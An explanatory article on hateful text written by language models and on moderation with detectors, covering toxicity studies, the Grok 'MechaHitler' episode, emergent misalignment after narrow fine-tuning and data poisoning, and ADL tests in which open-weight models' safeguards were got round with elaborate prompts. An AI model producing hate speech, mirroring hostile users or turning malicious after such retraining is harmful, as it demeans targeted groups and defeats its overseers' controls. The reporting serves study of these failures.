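# Hate speech written by language models, and why moderation with language models struggles to keep up

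## What counts as hate speech, and how online text is moderated

Hate speech is communication that attacks or demeans people because of an identity such as religion, ethnicity, gender or disability. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now write it in large quantities, and companies that run social networks and forums use the same kind of program to find and remove it. Reviewing what users post and enforcing a site's rules is called content moderation.

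Developers make a language model by training a program on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, until it can predict which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. The model writes by making these predictions one after another. Developers then train it further to give useful answers and refuse harmful requests. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can monitor and block its use. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter without the developer being able to monitor it. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 372 studies of language models and harmful content, and sorts them by whether the models appear as a source of harm or a means of preventing it.

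### The definition and its neighbours

In *Understanding hate speech*, the United Nations defines hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group "on the basis of who they are". The grounds are religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or any other identity factor. This is a working definition for the UN's own programmes, and international law has no universal definition.

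The wording is broad and requires no threat, swearing or proof of harm. It does require a link to identity, which separates hate speech from toxicity. Toxicity covers rude, abusive or threatening language whether or not it targets an identity group, so abuse about someone's driving is toxic but not hateful. The best-known measure of toxicity is Perspective, a free Google service that scores comments. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion", and treats attacks on identity as a separate attribute with its own score. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but much of the published research relies on its scores.

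Harassment is an attack on particular people, for any reason or none. It overlaps with hate speech whenever the attack is based on the target's identity. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, content against an individual that YouTube's hate speech rule does not cover may still break its harassment rule.

Platforms permit some opinions that many people find offensive. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, protects people but not "concepts or institutions", so it generally allows attacks on a religion's doctrine that it would prohibit if they were aimed at the religion's followers. Meta also lets users criticise immigration policy, or argue that certain military and teaching jobs should go to one sex only.

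Whether hate speech is illegal is a different question, and the answer varies by country. Holocaust denial is a crime in some countries, while in the United States the First Amendment protects most hateful opinion from government punishment. A company's rules can be stricter or looser than the law, so Meta gives users in the European Union a separate form to report content they think breaks their country's hate speech law.

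Implicit hate is hate speech that contains no slurs, profanity or threats and relies instead on stereotypes, code or insinuation. Programs that search for bad words therefore miss it. Zhang and colleagues list its usual devices, including euphemism, sarcasm and metaphor, and point out that readers need shared background knowledge to catch the meaning.

### Four hard cases

A newspaper may print a slur because a politician shouted it at a rally. Judged by its words alone, the report contains pejorative language about a group, which fits the United Nations definition, but the reporter is quoting the slur rather than aiming it at anybody. Meta and YouTube both allow such quotation, under different conditions. Meta allows a slur in a post that reports or condemns it if the speaker's intention is clear, and may remove the post if it is not. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* requires the documentary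 or educational context to appear in the images or audio of the video itself, not just in the title or description. A clip explained only in its caption could therefore stay up on Facebook but be removed from YouTube.

Slurs that their targets have reclaimed are harder to moderate, because the right decision often depends on who is speaking. Meta's rule allows self-referential and empowering uses, but the company sometimes removes them anyway. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) concerns five posts, only one of them in English, that Meta took down under this rule in 2025. They included a Greek podcast clip in which a drag performer describes their own manner, an affectionate greeting between friends in Ecuador, and a Hindi video about a Dalit hero of resistance to British rule. Meta restored all five, but only after the Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions,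 had drawn attention to them. Asking the targeted community may not settle such cases either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of automated moderation and reclaimed language, starts from the hypothesis that members of the same community will agree little about texts that contain slurs.

A reply that condemns hate, which researchers call counterspeech, often repeats the very words it objects to. In *Echoes of Discord* (2025), two doctoral students with expertise in the subject judged whether replies to hate speech were counterspeech, and they agreed on 95% of cases. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.79. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, because one label was much more common than the other. This is good agreement between two specialists on a narrow question. However, some of the replies that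 the paper prints as counterspeech contain insults, and a detector that counts rude words would misjudge them.

The last case is a calm, grammatical sentence stating that members of some group are by nature less capable than other people. The United Nations definition covers it as discriminatory language, even though its wording may be polite. Platforms treat such statements differently. YouTube bans stereotypes that promote hatred, including those presented as fact. Meta uses "harmful stereotypes" much more narrowly, to mean dehumanising comparisons that have historically been used against a group and are often linked to offline violence. Its list of banned insults also covers some polite sentences, such as unsupported claims that one group is inherently less intelligent than another, but a demeaning generalisation outside the lists may be allowed. Under rules that TikTok (2024) has since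 replaced, a post that demeaned a protected group only indirectly could stay online but be excluded from the main feed.

Some of the platforms' rules contradict each other. Meta expressly permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate, while YouTube prohibits claims that a protected group is mentally deficient or diseased. The rules also change over time. Meta loosened its policy in January 2025, and its change log contains older prohibitions that are missing from the current text, including bans on comparing women to household objects and on stating that a protected group does not exist. The law professor Kate Klonick told The Intercept (2025) that drawing such lines was "always a political enterprise". Because the rules change, the same post can count as hate speech in one year's data and as acceptable in the next.

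Researchers face the same trouble when they build test sets, because they can only test a detector against labels that people assign. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) found substantial disagreement in a pilot of 500 hateful texts over where a stereotype ends and misinformation begins, and over when harsh criticism becomes dehumanising. The researchers then wrote detailed guidelines. Training does not remove every difference. *IYKYK* cites earlier work in which amateur annotators labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both groups had been trained.

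*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports higher agreement. It applied the United Nations definition to 11,016 texts from six language models. Two authors labelled each text, a third labelled those they disagreed on, and the majority label was used. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.846. Agreement on the harder texts was probably lower, because 3,178 of the texts were labelled as refusals, which are easy to recognise. Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the text, from 0.961 for GPT-4 to 0.610 for OPT, an older open-weight model from Meta. A majority vote records a two-to-one split as a single label, so the detector's final score does not reflect the disagreement.

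Definitions of hate speech also differ between detectors. Shen and colleagues looked at the seven most downloaded hate speech detectors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and kept only the four whose definitions matched their own.

### The dispute over defining antisemitism

Some figures on what language models write about Jews depend on a disputed definition, the *Working definition of antisemitism* (2016) from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. The definition describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews", and adds eleven examples. Several are uncontroversial, such as Holocaust denial and myths of a world conspiracy. Others concern Israel, such as calling the existence of a State of Israel a racist endeavour or holding the country to standards not expected of other democracies.

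More than 300 scholars have signed the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, a rival text from 2021. They object that the IHRA wording is unclear and that seven of its eleven examples focus on Israel. The two texts overlap a good deal, and both treat it as antisemitic to hold Jews collectively responsible for what Israel does, but they differ on some specifics. Under the Declaration, opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not antisemitic on its face, and neither is criticism that some people would see as a double standard.

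Kenneth Stern, lead drafter of the 2004 text that IHRA later adopted, has become a prominent critic of its use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Bad Deal*, Stern writes that the text was meant to help data collectors in different European countries count the same things, and that nobody intended it as a hate speech code. The European Commission's *Definition of antisemitism* gives the main argument on the other side, which is that the examples matched what the vast majority of Jewish Europeans in a survey perceive as antisemitic. This argument is serious because definitions of hate speech elsewhere give weight to how its targets experience it, but it does not settle whether a list made for counting incidents is precise enough for removing posts.

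Governments have mostly sided with IHRA's definition of antisemitism. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, which campaigns for the definition, counted 47 national governments among its adopters on 1 January 2026. Italy's parliament went further and wrote it into law on 17 November 2026, by 147 votes to 93 and without penalties for offenders (The Jerusalem Post, *Italy adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism in new law*). Amnesty International USA, in *Italy* (2026), warned that blurring antisemitism with criticism of Israel would make real antisemitism harder to identify.

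The dispute matters for moderation because IHRA lists training AI tools among the uses of its definition. IHRA says its examples "could" be antisemitic "taking into account the overall context". Annotators who use the examples as a checklist ignore that condition, and a detector trained on their labels will flag posts about Israel that would not count as antisemitic under the Jerusalem Declaration.

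### From post to decision

In a moderation pipeline, a detector scores each submitted post, for example from 0 to 1. The detector may be a small classifier or a language model prompted with a written policy. Discourse, which makes forum software, explains that Perspective's toxicity score came from a model trained on people's ratings of comments, on a scale from very toxic to very healthy. The software then compares the score with a threshold the operator has chosen.

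Sites use these scores in different ways. The Discourse plug-in for Perspective can ask users whether they really want to publish a high-scoring post, and can flag the post for a human moderator. Large platforms often use two thresholds. They allow posts that score below the lower one, automatically remove posts that score above the upper one, and send the rest to a human reviewer. Moderation can also start with a user's report. One entry in the European Union's public database of moderation decisions, the DSA Transparency Database's *Statement of reason details* (2026), records that TikTok removed a post in response to such a report, citing harassment and bullying.

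Removal can bring further penalties. YouTube usually answers a first violation with a warning, and may terminate a channel after three strikes in 90 days. The author can appeal, and on Meta's platforms a user who loses may take the case to the Oversight Board. It is unclear how well appeals work. The Board has asked Meta to prioritize appeals that cite an exception, such as reclaimed language, for human review, and Meta is still assessing whether it can. In 2024 the Board also asked Meta to publish accuracy audits that can be compared across languages, but by June 2026 Meta had not shared the data.

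### Counting the mistakes

A detector can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is an acceptable text wrongly flagged, like the five posts that Meta restored. A false negative is a hateful text wrongly let through. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags. F1 combines the two into one score from 0 to 1:

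F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 100 posts arrive, 20 of them hateful and 80 acceptable. The table gives invented results for a single detector at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed (false negatives) | Acceptable, flagged (false positives) | Acceptable, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 2 | 18 | 62 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
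| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 79 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Lowering the threshold catches more hate speech but also wrongly flags more acceptable posts. F1 is almost the same at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, although 18 acceptable posts are wrongly flagged at 0.3 and half the hate speech is missed at 0.8. An operator therefore can't tell from F1 alone which kind of error to expect.

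The same numbers show why platforms employ human moderators. With thresholds at both 0.3 and 0.8, the software automatically removes 11 posts, allows 64, and sends 25 to a moderator. If the moderator judged all 25 correctly, the whole system would catch 18 of the 20 hateful posts and wrongly remove one acceptable post. But moderators would have to review a quarter of all posts.

Published scores can mislead because they depend on the metric. Shen and colleagues report a macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for acceptable ones. At the 0.5 threshold, this average is 0.84, while the same detector's F1 for hateful texts alone is 0.75. Accuracy can mislead even more, since a program that labeled all 100 posts acceptable would be right about 80 of them.

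A detector's precision also depends on how common hateful posts are. Hateful texts made up 46% of the set on which Shen and colleagues tested their detectors, but hate is far rarer on most platforms. If the 20 hateful posts were among 10,000 posts, the detector in the middle row of the table would still catch 15 of them, but it would also flag about 624 acceptable posts, and its precision would fall from 75% to roughly 2%.

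## How language models come to write hateful text

A language model can come to write hate in four ways. It may reproduce hate from its training text without being asked. It may continue the tone of a hostile message. It may comply when a user asks for hateful text. Or whoever controls the model may retrain it or rewrite its standing instructions in a way that leads it to write hate. Readers of the posts usually can't tell which of these happened, but a different person is responsible in each case, and each needs a different fix.

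### Hate absorbed from training text

A model that predicts the next word gives some probability to every kind of sentence common in its training text. If a few per cent of that text is abusive, the model will sometimes write abuse, even after a harmless opening.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happened. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each in half. Five models of the time then wrote 25 short continuations of each first half. Perspective scored the continuations, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

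The chance that a model would write at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts ranged from 44% to 60% when the opening was not toxic, and from 82% to 90% when it was. These numbers are high partly because 25 attempts is a lot. GPT-2's 48% for non-toxic openings corresponds to about one toxic continuation in 40 if every opening carried the same risk, and to somewhat more than that if a few openings carried most of the risk.

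The evidence that this toxicity came from the training text is fairly good. Gehman and colleagues scored the web pages that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2 and found 4.3% of them toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 4,000 of the pages had also appeared on WhiteRights, a forum that Reddit has banned. They then trained GPT-2 further on other web pages. Non-toxic pages lowered the figure from 48% to 23%, while toxic pages raised it to 77%. Blocking a list of slurs and swearwords lowered it only from 48% to 43%, which means much of the toxicity did not depend on those words.

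These findings concern toxicity rather than hate speech, and Perspective measures both imperfectly. It tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity. When three of the researchers rated 100 of GPT-2's texts, their agreement with Perspective was 80%.

The models in that test only continued text. Developers have since trained such models further to turn them into chatbots, which appears to have greatly reduced hateful output. In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) sent hateful messages to GPT-3.5, a descendant of the GPT-3 that Gehman and colleagues tested. Annotators found hate in none of 100 replies to one set of messages and in 7 of 100 replies to another. They found none in GPT-4's replies to either set. The two studies gave the models different tasks and counted different things, so their figures indicate that hateful output fell, but not by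 how much.

Later training has not removed this source of hateful text. Maarten Sap, one of the researchers behind *RealToxicityPrompts*, said in 2025 that chatbots "are trained on the grossest parts of the internet", as quoted in The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism*. Nobody intends this kind of hate. Developers come closest to deciding on it when they choose the training text, and OpenAI had tried to screen the text it used for GPT-2.

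### Imitating hostile input

A user's message is part of the text that a model continues, so a hostile message makes a hostile continuation more likely. Gehman and colleagues cut human-written web sentences in half and found that the second half was very slightly less toxic when the first half was toxic, since writers usually confined the abuse to one part of the sentence. The models' continuations, by contrast, were more toxic when the prompt was toxic. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of a large Google model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

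Piot and Parapar tested the same tendency in conversation. They sent more than 26,000 hateful English messages to seven models without saying what to do with them, then repeated the test on one model, Mistral, with a safety prompt. One set of messages contained more slurs and insults than the other. A classifier judged every reply. Annotators then labelled 1,600 replies by hand, 100 for each model and message set, without seeing the classifier's verdicts. The table gives the percentage of replies that the classifier and the annotators each judged hateful.

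| Model | Fewer slurs: classifier | Fewer slurs: by hand | More slurs: classifier | More slurs: by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68 | 80 | 35 | 56 |
| Vicuna | 17 | 4 | 37 | 58 |
| Llama 3 | 50 | 55 | 34 | 61 |
| Mistral | 59 | 69 | 43 | 68 |
| Mistral with safety prompt | 27 | 32 | 18 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 5 | 1 | 21 | 1 |

The hosted models, the last three in the table, did far better than the open-weight ones. Where the two methods disagree, the hand labels are more reliable. Annotators judged 96% of GPT-3.5's replies to the first set to be counterspeech, and the classifier probably mistook some of that for hate. Elsewhere in the study, it flagged as hate 18 of 100 Mistral replies that annotators had all labelled as counterspeech. Its 21% for Gemini also conflicts with the paper's remark that Gemini produced hardly any hate.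 But the hand-labelled sample is also biased, because the researchers drew it from messages where the classifier had flagged at least one model's reply. The percentages of hateful replies would be lower for an ordinary selection of hateful messages.

Llama 2's result is odd, because Piot and Parapar used the version that Meta had trained for conversation. The open-weight models may have received the bare message and treated it as a passage to continue. Some of the printed replies look like continuations, including one that consists of a news site's address followed by what purports to be an extract from an article. If so, the study measured how these models behave when run without the usual chat set-up, which is a realistic case for open-weight models but not for a commercial chatbot.

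The tone of the message mattered as well as its content. Piot and Parapar had 100 of the messages rewritten politely with their hateful meaning intact. By the classifier's count, hateful replies fell from 57% to 16% for Llama 2 and from 47% to 10% for Mistral. Annotators, who are better at recognising polite hate, put the figures for replies to the polite versions at 26% and 15%. But the classifier also counted fewer hateful replies from both Llama models and Mistral to the set with more slurs. Piot and Parapar attribute this to obvious slurs making the models more likely to avoid the tone of the message.

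Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an early and much cruder case. It went live on Twitter in March 2016 and drew on what users wrote to it. Trolls fed it racist and sexist messages, often through a function that repeated what they typed. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, after it posted more than 96,000 tweets. Jacobin's *Grok's Antisemitic Meltdown Was Entirely Predictable* (2025) argues that users could exploit Tay because chatbots operate "without knowledge of the meaning of their responses".

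That claim is more debatable for today's models than for Tay, but it attributes the intent correctly. The trolls meant the hate that Tay repeated and Microsoft did not, although it had built a program that repeated strangers' words in public. Intent is harder to assign for the replies in Piot and Parapar's study, because a user who sends a chatbot a hateful remark has expressed hate but has not necessarily asked for more of it.

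### Hate written at a user's request

Chatbot training rewards a model for producing the content and style the user asked for. A model that can write a speech for a character or an advertisement in a given voice can also write propaganda against a minority. Developers teach refusal separately, by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals.

Developers can train a model without the habit of refusing. OpenAI has "helpful-only" versions of its models for internal evaluations, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how one was made from GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the examples of refusals from the training data, then trained the model with a reward for answering every query. A helpful-only version of o3-mini still refused in some subject areas, though.

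Many tests have measured how often ordinary chatbots refuse requests for hate, and a small one by CNN shows that developers set different limits. According to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*, the correspondent asked paid versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok the same leading question about Jews. All three gave answers without hate. After a further instruction about tone, only Grok changed its answer and wrote antisemitic text.

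When a user asks for hateful text, the intent is the user's, but the request alone does not reveal it. The CNN correspondent wanted a news story. Shen and colleagues asked six models for hate speech to test detectors, and other researchers did the same to build ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written implicit hate. Somebody planning to harass a neighbour could type the same words. These users differ in what they do with the text afterwards, which the company running the model usually can't see.

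### Retraining

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples. The obvious way to make a model hateful is to fine-tune it on hateful examples, and Fortune (2022) reported on one that Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from the forum 4chan. Examples without hateful text can also make a model malicious. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

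Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They put 44 open-ended questions to each retrained model and used another model to count the answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model retrained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Retraining on correct answers in the same subjects did not produce the effect. Refusal training made no meaningful difference, since a version of GPT-4o without it went wrong to a similar degree. The effect appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code three quarters of the examples had to be bad.

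The rate of misaligned answers varies a good deal between models and training sets. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. Hate speech is not measured separately in these rates, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers retrained several Qwen and Llama models on examples that were acceptable in their own setting, then asked the models questions about gender equality, where the same behaviour was inappropriate. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, even though a developer checking each training example for sexism would have found nothing wrong.

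To find out why the effects of narrow retraining spread, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after retraining. One of the features that increased most is usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include quotations from a Nazi war criminal and a misogynist. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o led it to start giving malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models made such answers rarer.

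One explanation is that a model learns from web text to speak as many kinds of character, some of them vicious. A vicious character is more likely than a competent assistant to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice strengthens that character and brings out the rest of its behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found support for this in four open-weight models. They traced the models' misaligned features to web pages about villains and domination. Retraining on those pages did not reliably produce misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same material did. It seems to matter that the examples show the assistant itself behaving badly.

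Other researchers think the explanation is incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on newer models, with secure code as the control, and proposed that retraining also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Changing the original training text also seems to offer little protection. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models trained on different mixtures of text about AI, including one filtered mixture, all became misaligned after narrow retraining.

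This kind of damage, at least, is easier to repair. OpenAI brought the model retrained on insecure code back to 0% misaligned answers by training it on 120 examples of secure code.

Retraining can make a model hostile without anyone intending it, as happened to Betley and colleagues. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could also do this on purpose by slipping wrong but innocent-looking answers into a model's training data, and that safeguards looking for malicious examples might miss them.

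### New instructions: Grok in July 2025

Most chatbots run with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. By adding a line to this prompt, the operator can change the chatbot's behaviour at once, without retraining it. In July 2025 the company xAI blamed a few such lines for the best-known case of a chatbot publishing hate.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on X, the social network he also owns. On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions that same weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Another update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours.

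On 8 July Grok replied to a screenshot of a woman whom it accused of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. CBS News reported that the reply hinted that the woman's surname, which is often Jewish, explained her conduct. A hint like this is implicit hate. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the account that Grok named appeared to be unconnected to the woman in the picture. Users asked what the remark about the surname meant, and Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right network Gab, welcomed the posts, and a user replying to Torba asked Grok which historical figure could best "deal with" the supposed problem. That day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A group of US senators wrote in Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re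 Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and began deleting posts, after complaints from users and from the Anti-Defamation League, which DW reported. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The full explanation came late on Friday, in an apology that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. The update of 7 July, xAI wrote, had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The company had run experiments to find which lines did the damage and had identified three. One described Grok as blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third asked it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

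According to xAI, whose account Willison (2025) also quotes, these old instructions led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. xAI removed the instructions and published the new system prompt. It called the episode an isolated incident and blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

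The explanation is consistent with the timing, and Piot and Parapar found that a prompt can have a large effect. A single instruction against hate speech cut the share of Mistral's replies that were hateful from 59% to 0.6% on the set with fewer slurs. An instruction that encourages hate speech could presumably do comparable harm. But xAI named the lines without giving any rates from its experiments, so outsiders could not judge how much of the behaviour each line caused.

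Critics had several reasons to doubt that three stray lines fully explained the episode. The instruction about politically incorrect claims was a deliberate change, made days before the accidental one. The senators described a pattern, because Grok had already expressed doubt in May that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. Engadget noted that some of the July posts contained Nazi references that no user had asked for, which fits poorly with Musk's complaint that Grok was too compliant. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the failure went beyond moderation and technical safeguards, and called the episode "a failure of vision, ethics, and responsibility". PBS reported that the factors experts blamed seemed likely to persist in Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. Even after the apology, Grok complied in CNN's test when two competitors did not, though one reporter's conversation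 is weak evidence.

A competing explanation is that the training data was at fault. xAI trains Grok on posts from X, where moderation has weakened under Musk. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, a researcher named Messing said this data might have become more hateful, but that it was hard to be sure without seeing it. Gradual drift would also not explain a sudden change after one update. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) found both Musk's account of an over-eager chatbot and the account of a hateful internet too simple. Most likely, the instructions triggered the behaviour, and the model's training had made it easy to trigger.

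There is no evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. But someone there did want a chatbot that would offend people and match the mood of a thread, and the company let it post publicly without catching what its instructions would do. The senators called this reckless, which is a different charge from malice. Some of the users who goaded Grok did want hateful posts. The posts were as demeaning to Jewish readers as if a person had written them, and they meet the United Nations definition of hate speech, which does not depend on the author's intent.

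Intent matters more when someone tries to stop the hateful text. xAI could stop the posts by switching off one account and deleting a few lines of the model's instructions. But a person who is using a model to write hate can look for another model if the first one's instructions are corrected.

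## How often safeguards against hateful text fail

Someone who asks a hosted model for hate speech may have to get past three layers of protection. Refusal training makes the model itself tend to decline. A safety filter is a separate program that checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over many conversations and lets the company restrict or close the account. OpenAI lists similar layers for its own models: trained refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

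Companies choose which harms each safeguard covers, and some safeguards leave out hate speech. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that pass some requests to a different model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's list of the subjects they cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The list does not include hate speech, though Anthropic was already running other classifiers and may well filter it with those.

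Most of this protection is lost when someone downloads a model, because the filter and the monitoring run only on the developer's computers. Refusal training is part of the downloaded files, but whoever has the files can change them. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models in 2026 and defeated the safeguards of every one. Most tests of hateful output use the files as the developer released them, so they probably understate what an altered copy would write.

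### Refusing, hedging and rebutting

A failure rate depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Suppose a user asks for an article that blames a minority for a financial crisis. The model may refuse, write the article, write it with a note that the text is for educational purposes only, or explain where the accusation comes from and why it is false. The note protects nobody, because the user can delete it and post the rest.

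A test that counts only refusals would mark that rebuttal as a failure, although a teacher would find it more useful than a refusal. A test that searches for offensive words may fail to distinguish the rebuttal from the hateful article, since both have to mention the accusation.

### The Anti-Defamation League's test of open-weight models

For *The Safety Divide*, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, put ten prompts to each of 17 open-weight models ten times, collecting 1,700 answers. Jewish Insider (2025) reported the study's most alarming figures that December. The models gave harmful answers 68% of the time to a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers, and 44% of the time to one that asked for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops.

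When asked for Holocaust denial, the models produced it in 14% of answers, or about 24 out of 170. This is the most relevant figure for hateful text, because the other two prompts, though worrying for other reasons, did not ask for hate speech.

The ADL combined three measurements into what it called a guardrail score. The refusal rate is the share of answers in which the model declines. The hedging rate, which the ADL calls an evasion rate, is the share in which the model adds a disclaimer or a fictional frame and supplies the content anyway. The harmful rate is the share that contain harmful content. The score is a weighted average:

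Guardrail score = W_R × refusal rate + W_E × (1 − hedging rate) + (1 − W_R − W_E) × (1 − harmful rate)

W_R and W_E are the weights for refusing and for not hedging. They varied by prompt, and refusing carried the most weight on prompts that the ADL thought a model should always refuse. The study also tested the hosted models GPT-4o and GPT-5, and its overall figures for them fit an average W_R of about a third. On that rough estimate, a model that rebutted every prompt faultlessly but never refused would score about 67 out of 100.

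Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84, the best result among the open-weight models that the ADL ranked, and refused 63% of the time. Google's Gemma-3 came last with 57. The hypothetical model that always rebuts would score closer to Gemma-3 than to Phi-4. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, another open-weight model, scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because it refused almost everything. The ADL treated it as an outlier and left it out of most results, acknowledging that refusing nearly every question inflates a model's score.

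The same weakness affects the comparison between the hosted models. GPT-4o scored 94 and the newer GPT-5 scored 75, but the ADL itself concluded that GPT-5's lower score might not mean worse answers. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers where an earlier model might have refused outright. On one prompt, GPT-4o refused 40% of the time and GPT-5 never did.

Fewer refusals can't explain the whole gap, because the researchers also put GPT-5's harmful rate at 26%, against 0% for GPT-4o. Some of that 26% may be rebuttals, however. The researchers scanned answers for keywords, and their examples for hate speech include "racist", "sexist" and "discriminate", so the scan could flag an answer that calls a stereotype racist in order to reject it. GPT-5 often described antisemitic stereotypes and discussed what was wrong with them. The scan could also miss implicit hate, which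 needs none of the listed words. People reviewed some of the answers, but the ADL accepts that some may still be misclassified.

One of the study's gravest findings has a similar problem. None of the open-weight models refused a prompt about an old conspiracy theory concerning Jews, and the ADL called this a profound failure to recognise hate speech. Whether it was depends on what the models wrote, since a model that doesn't refuse could produce either propaganda or a history lesson.

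The ADL rightly calls the work an exploratory case study. The choice of models was not representative, and the study does not report the system prompts or the settings that control how much a model's answers vary. The missing prompts matter because Piot and Parapar found that one added instruction could nearly eliminate hateful replies from Mistral. The range from 57 to 84 suggests that open-weight models differ in how they handle such requests, but it is too crude to rank them reliably.

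Journalists also disputed the ADL's claim that people could "easily" manipulate the models. *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism*, a news agency story in The Forward, objected that the researchers used lengthy prompts that "sounded anything but easy". Some prompts wrapped the request in an elaborate invented scenario. The criticism is a fair warning against reading the 14% as the risk to ordinary users, who would not write such prompts. It is weaker as a defence of the models, because the ADL wanted to imitate a savvy user without technical skill, and such a person needs to write an elaborate prompt only once.

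### What the AI Index rewards

The ADL's next study, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), dealt with ordinary users. It announced an AI Index based on more than 25,000 chats held between August and October 2025 with ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama. Human and AI evaluators assessed the answers. Scores ranged from 21 to 80 out of 100, and Claude's was the highest.

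This index uses different criteria from the guardrail score. In one test, the researchers gave the models an article that denied the Holocaust and asked for a summary with talking points supporting it. Daniel Kelley, who directs the ADL's technology centre, explained in JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* that a model scored higher for refusing and explaining why, and lower for complying, so a refusal without an explanation was no longer the ideal answer. A model could also lose marks for failing to challenge a hateful idea that the user raised, so a score of 21 does not mean that the model wrote hate speech in 79% of chats.

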